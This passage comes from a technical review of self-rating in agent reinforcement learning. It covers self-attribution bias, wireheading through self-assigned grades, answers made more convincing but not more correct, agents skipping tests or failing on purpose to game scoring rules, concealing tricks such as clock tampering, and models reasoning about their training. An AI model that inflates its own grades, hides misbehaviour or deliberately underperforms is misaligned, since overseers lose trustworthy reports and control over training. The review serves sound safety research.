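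*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) confirmed with simulations that stable preferences produce this pattern. Chen and Risen also observed it in people who rated everything twice before making any choice. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, although part of it can be recovered. The practical objection still holds, because the simulations and the experiment don't rely on the proof.

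One way to rule out existing preferences as the cause is to have people choose blindly. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told 21 people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, but showed them only strings of symbols. The participants pressed a button for the left or the right, and only then saw which destination they had "chosen". Their ratings of the chosen destinations rose, although those choices couldn't have reflected any preference. Ratings did not change in two further experiments where a computer openly made the choice.

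The real effect is smaller than psychologists once believed. Izuma and Murayama combined four results that dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier analysis of studies that mostly used the standard experiment had found 0.61.

Experiments on agents can run into the same problem. If an agent rates routes A and B equally, chooses A and then rates A higher, it may have chosen A because of something that wasn't reflected in the first rating. Khullar and colleagues avoid this in their main comparison by having a model rate the same patch in both kinds of conversation. In their multiple-choice experiment, models rated the options, chose one and rated them again, and they rated their chosen option higher the second time. That rise alone would prove little, but the baseline also required a choice, so a larger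 rise when the option appeared as the model's own is evidence of bias.

### Consequences for training on self-ratings

Khullar and colleagues measured ratings but did not train agents on them, so the effects on training must be inferred. Their results suggest that the conversation in which a model gives its rating could matter a great deal. A group baseline removes leniency that applies equally to all attempts, but not extra leniency towards the bad ones.

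In a group of eight attempts with two successes, rated as in the earlier example, the difference between success and failure accounts for about 68% of the variation in ratings when successes average 8 and failures 3. When they average 8.4 and 5.8, it accounts for only 36%, and the rest is noise. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores the size of the signal but amplifies the noise too. The agent would still learn in the right direction on average, but more slowly.

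Models that rate past actions are usually given the outcome, whereas the raters in this experiment had no test results. Information that an attempt failed would probably limit how favourably a model could rate the whole attempt. But it wouldn't show which of thirty steps caused the failure, so a biased rater could still rate the decisive mistake too favourably and attribute the failure to the environment or a harmless step.

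The obvious precaution is to copy the record into a new conversation and present it as text from the user. The same model can still do the rating, but it has to process the whole record again, whereas a follow-up question can reuse the computation already done. For an attempt of 100,000 tokens, the extra computation is noticeable. *AgentEvolver* already has a different model read the record in a separate prompt, so its labels should be less exposed to this bias than those of an agent that reviews its attempt at the end of the same conversation.

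A model's preference for its own work over other models' work probably matters less in ordinary GRPO training. All attempts in a group come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for the model's own work cancels out. The preference would matter if the group also contained demonstrations by a stronger model, because the rater could then prefer the agent's worse attempt to the demonstration the agent should learn from.

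Any check of the ratings should use the agent's own recent actions, rated in the same kind of conversation as in training. The bias on code largely disappeared when the patch came from another model, so a check that uses attempts from an earlier checkpoint might also miss it, particularly if training has changed how the agent writes.

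## What happens when the ratings decide the agent's reward?

A biased rating misleads an agent, but outcomes can correct the bias as long as the reward comes from doing the task. If the rating is itself the reward, the agent can also get more reward by rating its actions higher. Researchers call it wireheading when an agent raises its measured reward by controlling the measurement instead of doing the task. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

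### Why a top grade beats honest work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, analyse the simplest case. At each step the model writes an answer and then a grade g between 0 and 1, and its reward is g. They prove that the best policy always gives itself the top grade.

The proof assumes that the top grade is always available and pays 1, while honest work pays at most r on average, with r below 1. An agent that always takes the top grade earns

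1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is the most any policy can earn. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best earns at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r. If honest grades average 0.7, each honest step costs the agent 0.3.

This result specifies the grade but not the answer. Nonsense with a top grade gets the same reward as a good answer with a top grade, so the agent has no incentive to keep doing the task or to abandon it. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the best policy.

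To test that, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three short tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the Control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its answer, but the reward was still the external score. In the Selfgrade condition, the reward was the model's own grade.

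On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, below the Control accuracy of about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the actual score, reached about 0.92 on summarisation and about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suspect that a guaranteed top grade is more tempting on ambiguous tasks, where honest work is likely to earn less reward.

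Inflation on summarisation was already about 0.55 in the Honest condition, so making the grade the reward added about 0.37. Even the 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the external score was ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference. A good summary in different words scores low, so a model that grades it 0.8 isn't necessarily wrong. This mismatch affects both conditions, so the difference between them is better evidence than either figure alone. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, Honest grades were about right or too low.

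Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good answers and high grades as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in this condition, so training may just have left Mistral's arithmetic skill intact.

The study tested two small models, which could manipulate the grade only by writing a higher number. They graded single answers without seeing the external scores, and no condition combined their grades with those scores. Most systems that use retrospective ratings are less extreme, because they show the rater the outcome and also reward the outcome itself.

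### When a mixture of ratings and outcomes is exposed

Training updated the words of the grade in the Honest condition too, yet it gave the model no incentive to inflate them. The average update to those words is

E[∇log π(g | s, y) · (R − b)]

where y is the answer, R the reward and b the comparison level. If R doesn't depend on g, this average is zero, because the probabilities of all possible grades add up to 1. The model's grading habits then drift only at random. A design is directly exposed if its reward rises with the rating and its update also reaches the words that state the rating. *AgentEvolver* isn't, because training never changes the separate model that writes its labels.

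Suppose the reward is the outcome plus λ times the agent's own rating. However small λ is, a higher rating increases the reward, so training pushes the ratings towards the maximum, which eventually makes them useless. The damage to training can still be limited, because once every attempt in a group has the top rating, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the ratings, and the outcome alone determines which actions training reinforces.

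The problem is worse if some actions consistently get higher ratings than others. If route B's ratings stay d higher than route A's, the agent will prefer B once λ · d exceeds 0.4, the gap between the two routes' on-time rates. A small λ prevents this, except in groups where every attempt fails and only the ratings differ.

Even if the update excludes the rating's words, the agent can still learn to produce work that its rater overrates. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training then made the accepted answers more probable than the rejected ones. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

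The wrong answers had become more convincing, so a more lenient judge was not the only cause. When Zhou gave the answers to a frozen copy of the original model, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89% on a smaller sample. A panel of three judges from other model families also accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. When Zhou rewarded matches with the true solution instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

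The size of the gap follows from simple accounting:

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) · (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy · (share of right answers rejected)

The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Here the limit was about 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the gap was 0.09. An agent therefore has the most room to gain from looking successful on tasks it usually fails, which are also the tasks for which researchers most want additional credit signals.

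### RePro's two sets of ratings

RePro is a mixed design, and its update trains the words the agent uses to state its online estimates. Training therefore directly rewards the agent for stating numbers that its later revision will match.

The rating-based rewards total at most 0.7 per attempt. An agent could collect all of it by always giving the same series of ratings, rising from 0% to 100%, both during the task and in the revision. A failed attempt would then earn the same 0.7 as a successful one, and the ratings would contain no information about either attempt.

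The revision prompt also makes agreement easy, because it lists the online estimate next to each action. In the wireless-mouse example, copying the online estimates unchanged would earn 0.64 and the revision described earlier earns 0.645, so careful revision adds almost nothing to the reward.

Ma and colleagues don't state whether the update also applies to the words of the revision. If it does, training can teach the agent to revise its estimates in whatever way brings the most reward. Even if it doesn't, the revisions can change, because the same weights produce both sets of estimates and the online estimates appear in the revision prompt.

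At the end of training, the larger models' ratings still varied between attempts. Revised estimates averaged 32 points higher in successful attempts than in failed ones for the 3B model, and 19 points higher for the 7B model. The gap was only 6 points for the 1.5B model, although it had access to the result when revising its estimates. Even the larger gaps are weak evidence that the ratings track individual steps, since the model is prompted to finish near 100 after a success.

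The harm is limited because the reward for success is far larger than any reward from the ratings. RePro's code also doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the ratings' effect stays small even when every attempt fails. But training lasted only 120 or 150 updates, so it's unclear what the ratings would look like after a much longer run.

### Rewards that the agent can influence

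Self-grading is one case of a broader problem, in which an agent learns what its reward is while trying to maximise it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions for such learning to be safe from manipulation.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment settle the reward function and the agent's experience only reveals those facts. In symbols, with μ ranging over possible environments,

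P(reward function | history) = Σ_μ P(reward function | μ) · P(μ | history)

A learning process meets the weaker condition, called unriggable, if the agent's policy doesn't change the reward function it learns on average. Otherwise, the process is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1. If both parents would give the same answer, which the child doesn't yet know, asking either one reveals a fact and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor, the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

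Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career turns out to be right. Asking the father is then 1 point better by both the banker's rewards and the doctor's. The child still asks the mother, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1. A riggable process can thus make an agent accept a guaranteed loss by every standard it might adopt.

Letting the ratings decide the reward can also make an agent avoid information. In a small grid world, an agent could ask two parents whether to become a doctor or a banker. Both would have said doctor, and the agent had learned this in training, but it never asked. Not asking kept it officially undecided between the careers, so it could collect the banker's money and credit itself with 4.9 points. Under the doctor's reward, it actually scored −0.1.

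Something similar could happen to a coding agent that earns its reward from ratings. Suppose its finished patch has a 60% chance of working. A rater gives 0.8 to a plausible patch without test results, 1 to a patch that passed a test and 0.1 to one that failed. Running the test earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 on average, so the agent gets more reward by skipping it. A calibrated rater would give 0.6 without the test and 1 or 0 with it. The average is 0.6 either way, so good calibration removes this particular incentive to hide evidence.

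However, being unriggable is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin flip. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the swap changes nothing on average and the process counts as unriggable. The program still does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

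An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect what the envelope contains, but one told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the note itself. A self-grade awarded at the end of an attempt is like the second envelope.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Another approach changes how the agent uses its reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) introduced value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u and tries to bring about situations with high utility under u.

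This isn't enough on its own, because an agent can manufacture evidence. Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess agent that thinks losing has a 2/3 chance of being worth −1 and a 1/3 chance of being worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to show +1. Only the theory that losing is good fits that reading, so the agent would become certain of it and value the loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter show that without a further restriction, the agent values each action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

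The restriction compares two predictions. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent expects to observe reward r in situation s, and C(r | s) the probability that the true utility of s is r, given what it believes about u. The agent may take an action only if B and C agree in every situation that could follow. Under this rule

Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

so on average the expected evidence leaves the agent's beliefs about u where they were, and the value of an action becomes

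V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The agent's value estimate no longer depends on the observed reward, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. In the chess example, the agent is certain that its altered sensor will show +1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth +1, so the rule forbids altering the sensor. Losing without altering the sensor is allowed, but its value is −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

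In self-grading, the rule would stop an agent from planning to write a grade of 1 for an answer it thinks has a 20% chance of being right. But the rule needs a belief C that training on the grades can't distort, and a language model's beliefs and grades come from the same weights. Everitt and Hutter prove the result only for a single action followed by a single reward, and they list longer sequences among their open questions.

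The agent's initial beliefs about u matter too. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) point out in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may conclude that its designers wanted the reward itself to be sent. No observation can refute that theory, because every reward the agent receives is consistent with it.

### Approval before or after the result

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes an agent that takes the action an overseer would approve of most, instead of pursuing outcomes the overseer would like. He expects this to keep most of the benefits of pursuing goals while being easier to define and more robust to errors. Approving an action is a smaller task than judging outcomes, which in principle requires the overseer to evaluate the whole future.

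MONA, a training method that David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025), uses approval in this way. At each step the agent receives an outcome reward, which is usually zero until the task is done, plus an approval reward for how much sense the action makes in the long term. It learns to maximise the sum for that step alone, so it gets no extra reward for what the action leads to later.

When an agent can cheat, it matters whether its actions are rated before or after the outcome is known. Suppose our delivery agent tampers with the clock that records its arrival, so that a late package counts as on time. A rater who sees the recorded success may label the tampering GOOD because of it. An overseer who rates the action in advance must judge whether changing a clock would help deliver a package, and won't approve it without a convincing reason.

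Past results can still influence ratings made in advance, though. People often approve of a plan because similar plans have worked before, and some of those successes may have come from undetected tricks. An overseer could refuse to learn from such experience, but its approval would then be less informed, and the agents it trains would probably be less capable. Retrospective ratings make the opposite trade-off, since knowing the outcome helps a rater trace a mistake but also lets it reward a trick that worked.

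None of this helps if the agent approves its own actions, since it can give itself full marks in advance as easily as afterwards.

### Long runs of self-rewarded training

The longest experiments use a simpler self-reward than a written grade. The model answers the same question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, with no check on whether that answer is correct.

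Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 attempts per problem. On all three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on separate competition problems was about double its starting accuracy, and on two of them it matched the accuracy reached by training on correct answers. On DAPO, the hardest and largest set, accuracy peaked after 400–600 updates, then collapsed as the self-assigned reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets when training continued past two passes through the data.

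In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model reasoned correctly at every step but then gave 0 as its final answer to match its other attempts.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model gives one wrong answer in 50% of its attempts and the right one in 30%, training removes the right one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across rewards based on agreement or confidence. The timing depended on the starting model rather than the training settings, and in particular on whether the model was more confident when it was right. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one of the models tested, a mathematics specialist, stayed stable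 under prolonged training with majority voting. It too collapsed, after about 200 updates, when its reward was its own certainty.

Some runs stayed stable. He and colleagues saw no collapse on very small sets of problems, even when all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable on DAPO by taking the majority answers from the original model before training and never updating them.

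It may seem odd that training on wrong labels works at all, even for a while. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates from majority labels and correct labels on five models. After correcting for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction. A wrong label on one problem pushes the weights in a direction unrelated to a wrong label on another, so in a large batch the errors mostly cancel, whereas correct labels share a direction and add up. As the batch grows, the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct one, approaches

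ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of problems with wrong labels, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the correct update for one problem. ρ_e measures how well the errors align with one another across problems, and ρ_g measures the same for the correct updates. If the errors don't align at all, ρ_e is 0 and the misdirection disappears, however many labels are wrong.

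Wilson and colleagues checked this by corrupting correct labels. The update kept its direction when they flipped 30% of the labels at random, but lost it when they flipped the same share by choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

By this account, a self-rater's consistent biases matter more than its occasional errors. If it overrates confident wording on every task, the errors all go in the same direction, and a larger batch won't average them out. Wilson and colleagues also stress that their result applies to single updates. Over a whole run, the model trained on correct labels still did better in the end.

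It is uncertain how far the collapses carry over to agents that rate their own steps. He et al. exclude systems in which a model grades its answers by judgement, and the majority-vote runs had no outcome reward to counteract the collapse. Zhou's experiment is closer to this case. After five rounds of training, the judge accepted about 90% of answers, with no clear change in accuracy.

### Models that reason about their training

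The agent doesn't need to know that it is in training for any of this to happen. Its grades inflate because updates make highly rewarded words more probable. A model that understands the process could choose its ratings deliberately. Africa and Ting warn that such a model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it. In systems where ratings decide which actions training reinforces, it could also use them to prevent training from changing some of its habits.

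Models show early signs of the reasoning this would take. Researchers at OpenAI observed what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about what a test is for and what it rewards. By the end of a training run focused on capabilities, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that the researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was in training. The reasoning can also be mistaken, as when a model realises that it is taking a safety test but still concludes that obeying a dangerous instruction earns the reward.

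## How can the ratings be kept accurate?

If training rewards an agent for giving higher ratings, the agent learns to give higher ratings. Training can reward accuracy instead, so that the agent gets as much reward for rating a bad action low as for rating a good one high. This only works if the agent can't get more reward by reporting something it doesn't believe.

### Paying for honest estimates

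A payment rule under which an honest estimate earns the most on average is called a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. If the agent states a confidence c, and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it earns

1 − (c − Y)²

When the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

1 − p·(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = p. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average by stating 20%, 0.80 by stating 0% and 0.35 by stating 90%.

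Small changes to the rule can remove this property. If the reward is 1 − |c − Y|, the same agent earns an average of 0.68 for reporting its honest estimate of 20% and 0.80 for reporting 0%, so it does best by rounding down to zero. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not reward honest doubt, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained that way will be overconfident.

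Hathidara, who trained agents to predict their own success, compared the Brier score with five other rules on recorded WebShop attempts. All six had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error, compared with 0.56 without any reward for confidence. The rule based on |c − Y| scored 0.84, but AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it wouldn't reveal most of the rounding that this rule encourages.

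In live training on ALFWorld, Hathidara added a small bonus for estimates near 50% to two of the four versions of the reward, to stop the agent from always answering 0 or 100. This bonus makes the scoring rule improper. With the plain Brier score and the bonus weight used, an agent with a 20% chance of success scores best by stating 29%. Estimates from the agents trained with the bonus ended up about 11 percentage points off on average, compared with 5 for those trained with a different term that rewards variety.

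A proper rule may still give the agent little reason to tell good attempts from bad ones. Only 5.7% of the steps in Hathidara's live test belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% every time would score 0.946 out of 1, which leaves only 0.054 to gain from telling attempts apart. The trained agents scored between 0.946 and 0.956. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds, and a group baseline would have corrected for that anyway.

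### Failing on purpose

Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can affect the outcome it predicts. Under the Brier score alone, an agent that deliberately fails and predicts a 0% chance of success gets the full reward of 1, while an agent that makes an honest attempt and correctly predicts a 20% chance gets 0.84 on average.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that models learn to do this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions and state its confidence. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

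The remedy is to pay for correct answers as well. If a correct answer earns 1 and the Brier penalty has weight k, an honest agent earns on average

p − k·p·(1 − p)

With k = 1 this equals p², which rises with p, so the agent always gains by improving its chances. With k = 2 it is negative whenever p is below 0.5, and the agent does better by failing on purpose and stating 0% confidence. To prevent this in general, a right answer given with the lowest confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. For the Brier score, this means k can't exceed 1.

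The table shows the accuracy of the same model, in per cent, on questions about supplied texts, some of which the experimenters had removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

With k = 2, the model lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. But on one set of mathematics problems the same reward did almost no harm, even on hard problems where only about a third of the answers were right. So a bad incentive doesn't always produce the bad behaviour within one training run.

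*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the k = 1 reward is safe because the Brier penalty can't exceed 1, whereas a logarithmic penalty has no limit. Tan and colleagues' results show that a limit isn't enough, because the k = 2 reward is unsafe even though its penalty is also limited.

This problem doesn't arise when the agent predicts events outside its control. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents to forecast real-world events using the Brier penalty as the only reward, and their forecasts improved.

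A rating given after an attempt cannot change that attempt. But if the update applies the accuracy reward to the agent's actions, the agent can learn to fail predictably in later attempts. Hathidara's update does this, giving accuracy the same weight as the outcome, which is the largest weight Tan and colleagues' condition allows. The agent's success rate on ALFWorld stayed at 19–20%. Applying the accuracy reward only to the words of the rating removes the direct incentive to fail predictably.

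### RetroAgent's one-sided reward

RetroAgent's stronger variant follows that principle. After each attempt, the agent writes a reflection containing a completion score, a lesson and a prediction of whether it succeeded. The reward for the reflection affects only the reflection's own words. Zhang and colleagues define it as

(task reward) × (1 if the prediction is right, otherwise 0)

The task reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, so a correct prediction of failure earns 0 × 1 = 0. If the agent has read its attempt and gives it a 20% chance of having succeeded, predicting success earns 2 on average and predicting failure earns nothing. Predicting success is the better choice however unlikely success is.

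Zhang and colleagues multiply by the task reward to put the two rewards on the same scale. Their settings list the reflection reward as 0 or 10. Those values fit the published formula, but they would also fit a program that gives 10 for any correct prediction, so the actual training may have been sounder than the formula suggests.

The results don't show whether the agent learned to recognise failure. Zhang and colleagues' smoothed curve of prediction accuracy dips slightly before step 75, then recovers and keeps rising. But an agent that always predicted success would also become more accurate as it got better at the task, and at RetroAgent's final success rate on WebShop it would be right 82% of the time. Measuring accuracy separately on failed attempts would show whether the agent had learned more than this.

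Training on reflections helped the agent act. Raising the weight of the reflection reward from 0 to 1 increased its success rate on WebShop from 75.8% to 82.3%. But more accurate predictions didn't necessarily help. The version with the most accurate predictions compared each attempt with an earlier one, and its agent succeeded only 77.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it inferred the result from differences between the two attempts without learning to judge a single attempt.

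The completion score determines the agent's bonus, but the agent isn't rewarded for making that score accurate. The update reinforces the whole reflection whenever the agent succeeds and correctly predicts success. Those reflections probably contain high completion scores, so training may also raise the scores the agent gives to its failures. Rewarding the prediction with the Brier score, after failures as well as successes, would fix the one-sided incentive. Checking the completion score would still require an independent measure of partial progress.

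### Learning to judge from tasks with answers

An accuracy reward requires something to compare the rating with. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a separate verifier to provide that comparison for mathematical proofs. Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and predicts the expert's score. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the predicted score and s is the expert's.

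A verifier trained this way can give a flawed proof the right score while describing flaws that aren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert assessments of the verifier's analyses, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the same model was used for both training and measurement, some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to get higher ratings without writing better analyses.

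The model that writes proofs had a familiar weakness. When it assessed its own proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues made the self-assessment part of its reward:

R = R_format · [0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m]

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment, and R_format checks the layout. Unlike RetroAgent's rule, this one pays for admitting failure. If m = 1, the self-assessment earns:

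| Result | Self-assessment | RetroAgent | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 10 | 0.24 |
| Success | Failure | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Success | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | Failure | 0 | 0.24 |

The weights also discourage the model from failing on purpose. A worthless proof with an honest assessment earns a total reward of 0.24. A serious attempt that has a 20% chance of being correct, and that the model assesses as flawed, earns 0.34 on average. However, the rule rewards the more likely verdict rather than an honest probability, so the model does best by giving its proof a 1 whether it is 51% or 99% sure the proof is correct.

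The trained model's self-assessments were informative enough to guide its work. Shao and colleagues had it write and revise proofs in 32 separate runs for each of 31 difficult olympiad problems. The verifier scored the proofs that the model rated highest well above the average of the 32. With much more computation, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Experts checked these proofs. On problems the system didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real gaps in its proofs.

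The reward ties self-assessments to the verifier's score, which can be wrong. If the verifier gives a flawed proof a 1, the model gets a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0.76 for pointing out the flaw. The two models may also miss the same mistakes, because each round of training on proof writing starts from the latest verifier's weights. Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by running many independent analyses of each new proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm the reported problems. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, and its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks. It needs a lot of computation, and it relies on a reader being able to find a proof's flaws in its text. By contrast, the record of a shopping trip may not show that a better product was on the next page.

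*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an attempt to extend good judgement to tasks without checkable answers. For tasks such as creative writing, the model compares pairs of its own responses against written criteria, and the resulting ranking provides the reward. Training also keeps updating the model's judgement, using its current attempts at problems with checkable answers. The report describes this step but gives no formula for the judge's reward.

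In an automated comparison, the finished model's creative writing won 85% of the time, and it ranked fifth in a public ranking based on people's blind votes. Those results measure the whole model, so they can't show how much the updates improved its judgement. Skill at checking a calculation may carry over to other tasks that require finding errors, but it is less clear why it would carry over to judging a story.

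The criteria can also introduce a bias that checkable problems won't reveal. One rule penalises any sentence explaining why the response is good, which stops the model from arguing for a higher score. But the criteria also discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong", and *Kimi K2* acknowledges that this may favour confident answers even when the matter is uncertain.

### Rewarding the report separately

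Some bad ratings come from incentives rather than poor judgement. Suppose the delivery agent tampers with the clock and earns 1 for arriving "on time". It then has to report what it did, and it earns another 1 if a judge accepts the report as honest. If the agent loses its first reward by admitting the trick, it earns 1 in total for an honest report. If it hides the trick, it earns 2, or nothing if the judge catches the lie. Hiding the trick therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 50%. If the agent instead keeps its first reward whatever it reports, it earns 2 in total for an honest report, and less on average for a lie if there is any chance of being caught.

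Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI used this separation in their 2025 work on confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a confession reporting whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the reward for the answer. They trained GPT-5-Thinking this way and tested it on hallucination, instruction following, scheming and reward hacking.

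The model often confessed to misbehaviour that it had hidden in its main answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaves. For example, if it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it failed to confess to about a fifth of its violations.

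Confession training assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the judge. Joglekar and colleagues found some support for this, especially for flagrant misbehaviour. Subtle mistakes are harder for the judge to verify, and a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. Confessions therefore help much more with concealment than with the false beliefs and poor calibration that affect ordinary ratings.

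Even if a model's confessions and answers are rewarded separately, both rewards train the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that training a model to confess could therefore affect how well it performs its tasks. The paper's method puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model works, so training the adapter can't change the main model's behaviour.

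Confessions are also difficult to use for credit assignment, because the agent that tampered with the clock keeps its reward and so keeps learning to tamper. Retrospective ratings are supposed to prevent this by lowering the credit for bad actions. One compromise is to let the rating determine the action's credit but train the rating itself only for accuracy. Training would then not reinforce a flattering rating for increasing the action's credit, but rewarding accuracy again requires evidence that the rater doesn't control.

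### Changing the rater

A different rater can remove some errors without any extra training:

| Rater | What it helps with | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new conversation | Self-attribution bias | Shared false beliefs, general leniency, changes in the rater during training | Reading the whole record again |
| Frozen earlier copy | Changes in the rater during training | The copy's original blind spots, which the agent can learn to exploit | Storing and running a second set of weights |
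| Different model | Some shared beliefs, and training pressure on the ratings | Mistakes that most models make | Access to another capable model |

Having the model rate its past actions in a new conversation takes fewer resources than the other options. It also avoids the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured on simple code patches, but it doesn't give the model any more knowledge.

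Freezing the rater stops it from becoming more lenient during training, but the agent can still learn to produce wrong answers that the frozen copy accepts, as it did in Zhou's experiment. A frozen rater may also become less suitable as the agent makes different mistakes.

Ratings can also become less accurate if the rater changes as the agent trains but isn't itself trained to rate. Training a model to act can evidently weaken its ability to report on its actions. In the simpler variant of RetroAgent, the agent reflects on its attempts but gets no reward for reflecting accurately. Its reflections became steadily less accurate as it got better at shopping, even though the prompt told it whether the attempt had succeeded.

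*Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples and makes any repairs before using it, then keeps it fixed while it is in use. Any repair must also pass the cases collected so far, as in software testing. For self-ratings, the counterexamples could be failed attempts that the previous rater approved. These tests catch only the kinds of failure that someone has already found.

Using a different model as the rater is the best of these options for catching false beliefs, but how much it helps depends on how much its errors differ from the agent's. Even the panel of other models in Zhou's experiment accepted most of the wrong answers. A stronger rater can also pass its own knowledge to the agent, which is useful for training but means the agent is learning from a teacher as well as from its own hindsight.

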